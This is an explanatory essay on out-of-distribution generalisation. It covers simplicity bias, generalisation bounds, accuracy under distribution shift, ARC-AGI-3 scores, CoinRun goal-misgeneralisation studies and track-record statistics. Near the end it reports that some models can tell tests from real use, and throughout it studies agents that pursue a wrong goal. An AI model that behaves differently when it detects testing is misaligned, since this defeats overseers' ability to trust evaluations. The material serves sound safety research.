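Real labels are much more compressible than coin flips. Someone with a trained network can recover them using only the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. Goldblum and colleagues tested this on data tables from many fields and on two standard collections of small photographs. For most of these datasets, the network and the corrections together took far fewer bits than the labels alone, so those labels almost certainly did not come from coin flips.

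Their other experiments suggest that networks are also biased towards simple data. They gave GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, number sequences generated by short formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for instance, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and this bias towards simple sequences was stronger in the largest version of the model than in much smaller ones.

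GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text. Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights. This untrained model generated repetitive strings such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 far more often than irregular ones. Training on text strengthened the preference.

They also gave tables of data to convolutional networks, whose architecture suits photographs, by turning each column into a pixel. The networks predicted outcomes such as airline delays well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated.

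### What a preference for simplicity guarantees

A short description also comes with a guarantee. If a rule h takes K bits to describe in a code fixed beforehand, then with probability at least 1 − δ over n i.i.d. training examples,

$$R_P(h) \leq \text{training error of } h + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose the hospital's classifier takes 10,000 bits to describe and fits a million training scans perfectly. With δ at 5%, its error under the training distribution P is at most 5.9%. Now add a 100-bit instruction to reverse the label of every scan with a density above 60. The training scans all have lower densities, so the new rule fits them equally well, and its bound is also 5.9%.

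A learner that gives more weight to shorter descriptions would still favour the original rule. With Solomonoff's weights, the second rule's extra 100 bits divide its starting weight by 2¹⁰⁰, so the learner would predict with high confidence that no reversal occurs. That prediction is probably right about lungs, but it comes from the starting weights, not the bound.

Goldblum and colleagues recognise this limit. Their argument is about learning problems on which a learner does badly, which they distinguish from out-of-distribution inputs on which a trained model fails. The argument gives a good reason to reject Wolpert's uniform average as a description of real tasks. But the worst-case theorem doesn't depend on that average, and neither does the argument that two rules can agree throughout training and differ in deployment.

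In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland accept that real data and networks both tend towards low complexity, but they ask what that complexity is measured relative to and why that measure is the right one. If the answer is that the measure has worked so far, the meta-no-free-lunch corollary applies.

Ebtekar and colleagues also discuss evidence, mostly from other researchers, that modern systems roughly approximate universal induction. Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that an unusually large share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A random setting that fits the data is therefore more likely to represent a simple function. Ebtekar and colleagues also cite arguments that the way large language models learn from examples within a single text resembles Bayesian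 inference, or even Solomonoff induction.

Other researchers trained networks on the output of random computer programs, and these networks predicted well on new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data alone can't explain this, since a network could fit the data and still give any output on other inputs. Part of the explanation must be a bias that the networks had before training.

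Ebtekar and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Narrow networks are not the same as short programs, and nobody has shown that the preference extends to all short programs or holds under practical training methods.

### Accuracy under shift

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of a wide range of trained models before and after a shift in the data, in tests including new versions of standard image collections, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The two accuracies had a strong, roughly linear relation, so models that did better on the original distribution also did better on the shifted one. The relation held across architectures, training times and amounts of data, and it was more precise than domain-adaptation theory would suggest.

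This was encouraging because it meant ordinary progress also improved performance under shift. But the relation doesn't imply high accuracy under the deployment distribution Q. A model with 95% accuracy at the first hospital might have 75% at the later one, and one with 90% might have 68%. To find out where the line lies, the engineers would need labelled scans from the later hospital.

Miller and colleagues also reported weaker correlations, for example under some artificial image distortions and on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) later showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to reverse the relation, so that higher accuracy in training conditions goes with lower accuracy elsewhere. A similar reversal occurred with the coloured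 digits, where the classifier that used colour did better in training than the one that used shape but far worse in the test.

More data from the same sources may not help either. *Data Mixture in Training Un-assures Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) analyses a classifier that separates two classes with a single cut-off. Suppose the measurements in each class have a standard deviation of 1. In one training source the class averages are −1 and 1, and in the other both are 1.2 higher. With equal amounts of data from each, the cut-off approaches 0.6. The table uses the paper's formula to show the error that remains with unlimited training data when both averages shift by some other amount in deployment.

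| Shift of both averages in deployment | Error with unlimited training data |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16% |
| 1.6 | 26% |
| 3.0 | 46% |

More training data bring the cut-off closer to 0.6, which is wrong for the larger shifts. Zhang and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they trained small networks to distinguish birds from cats in upright images and images turned by 60 degrees. More training images reduced the error at nearby angles, but at large angles it stayed high and did not fall steadily. In other cases, such as training on one image collection and testing on a similar one, the error fell with more data in the usual way.

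### Unfamiliar games

These image experiments used much smaller models than today's leading systems. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, poses problems meant to be new to current models. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every game. The best frontier model at the test's release scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026).

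In September 2026 the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software that connects any company's model to the games in the same way. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that included memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

This large improvement counts strongly against the view that such models can only repeat their training data. It is also what optimists would expect if unfamiliar tasks share structure with familiar ones.

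The result is less informative about guarantees, because the games come from a particular source. Their designers chose games that people can solve and whose rules a player can discover within the game. A high score on hidden games is good evidence of how a system will do on further games from the same designers, but weaker evidence of how it will do on tasks that nobody designed, such as recognising a new disease, where the information needed may be missing or ambiguous. The format had also been public for six months by September, so developers could prepare for it.

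The games also let the player test a guess and see the result, so a good score partly reflects a model's ability to learn from feedback after training. The hospital's classifier gets no such feedback if nobody checks its answers.

### The coin at the end of the level

In some experiments, researchers train a system in situations where two rules agree, then test it where they differ. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent chooses actions, and training makes it more likely to choose actions that lead to reward. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward.

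Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. They tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward could not distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

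An agent that ignores the coin can still touch it by accident. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles could explain all of this small difference.

A preference for simplicity may even have caused the mistake. An agent can go right without recognising coins, so going right is plausibly the simpler rule. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features than the intended goal does. The same bias that helps a network ignore a reversal at a density of 60 could therefore lead an agent to ignore the coin.

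They found that goal misgeneralisation became much less common when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level in training, and the agent could then find coins anywhere. This success outside the range of the training data supports the optimists, but the researchers knew that they had to vary the coin's position.

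Armstrong and colleagues instead let the agent gather information in the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared images from 50 test levels with the training images and produced two candidate goals. A person then chose between them by looking at an example of each. After further practice in levels of the new kind, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. Without the person's choice, an agent that pursued both goals got it in 65.42%. ACE used unlabelled inputs from the new levels, though it received no reward there, and its better result also required a person's choice.

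### Predicting which goal an agent will follow

Two parts of the CoinRun agent's network learned different substitutes for the coin, so even "go to the right" doesn't fully describe what the agent learned. One part chose actions and the other estimated future reward. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent continued through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

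In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. Nothing in the training data determined whether colour or shape mattered.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained 12 agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, and another 96 to reach one object and then a different one. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of the earlier result. Both studies used convolutional networks in mazes, so the type of architecture was not enough to predict which feature an agent would follow.

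The agents' choices were still far from random. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences. A simple model of how preferences develop also predicted how agents behaved after kinds of training that the model had not covered. This suggests that out-of-distribution behaviour can follow regular patterns, at least in small mazes. Such predictions are not guarantees, because they rely on the observed behaviour of other agents.

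*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves when standard training can produce an agent that follows the wrong goal. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in 1% of training levels. An agent that always follows the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce that agent. If the goals conflict in 90% of deployment levels, and the agent can lose more than 0.8 in each by following the wrong one, it can lose more than 0.72 on average. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, so it is compatible with the success of randomising 2% of the CoinRun levels.

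Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If training reduces the largest shortfall on any level to 0.01, the average shortfall is at most 0.01 for every mix of those levels.

This guarantee covers every deployment distribution over the levels that training can reach. It requires a simulator that can produce all the relevant levels and a correct reward in each. In experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust than standard training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal.

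### What a track record proves

Most users of a large model have no theorem about it and rely on its record. Suppose a system has handled 3,000 independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of such a record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

If a system handles 3,000 test cases without a failure, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, provided later cases come from the same source. They can calculate this without knowing the system's architecture or training. To show the same way that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million cases without a failure.

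The cases must also be independent. If the 3,000 cases were 30 scans from each of 100 patients, and the system always got either all or none of a patient's scans right, they would count as only 100 trials, and the limit would be about 3%.

Optimists consider the proviso about later cases reasonable for a widely used model, because its users already make a very wide variety of requests and next month's will mostly resemble this month's. People make the same assumption when they rely on a medicine or an aircraft with a good record, and they can keep monitoring for change.

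Critics reply that the proviso assumes away the problem. If a CoinRun agent completed 3,000 new levels with the coin at the end, the calculation would correctly predict success on more such levels, but it would not apply to levels with the coin elsewhere. Apollo Research and OpenAI also reported in September 2025 that some models can distinguish tests from real use, so a test record may be a poor sample of real use even when the tasks look the same.

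Both sides can accept the calculation and still disagree about how closely future cases will resemble past ones. Suppose 99% of later cases come from the same source as the record and 1% are of a new kind. The system might fail on every case of the new kind, so the record limits the overall failure rate only to about 1.1%. A record ten times as long, again without failures, would lower that limit only to about 1.01%.
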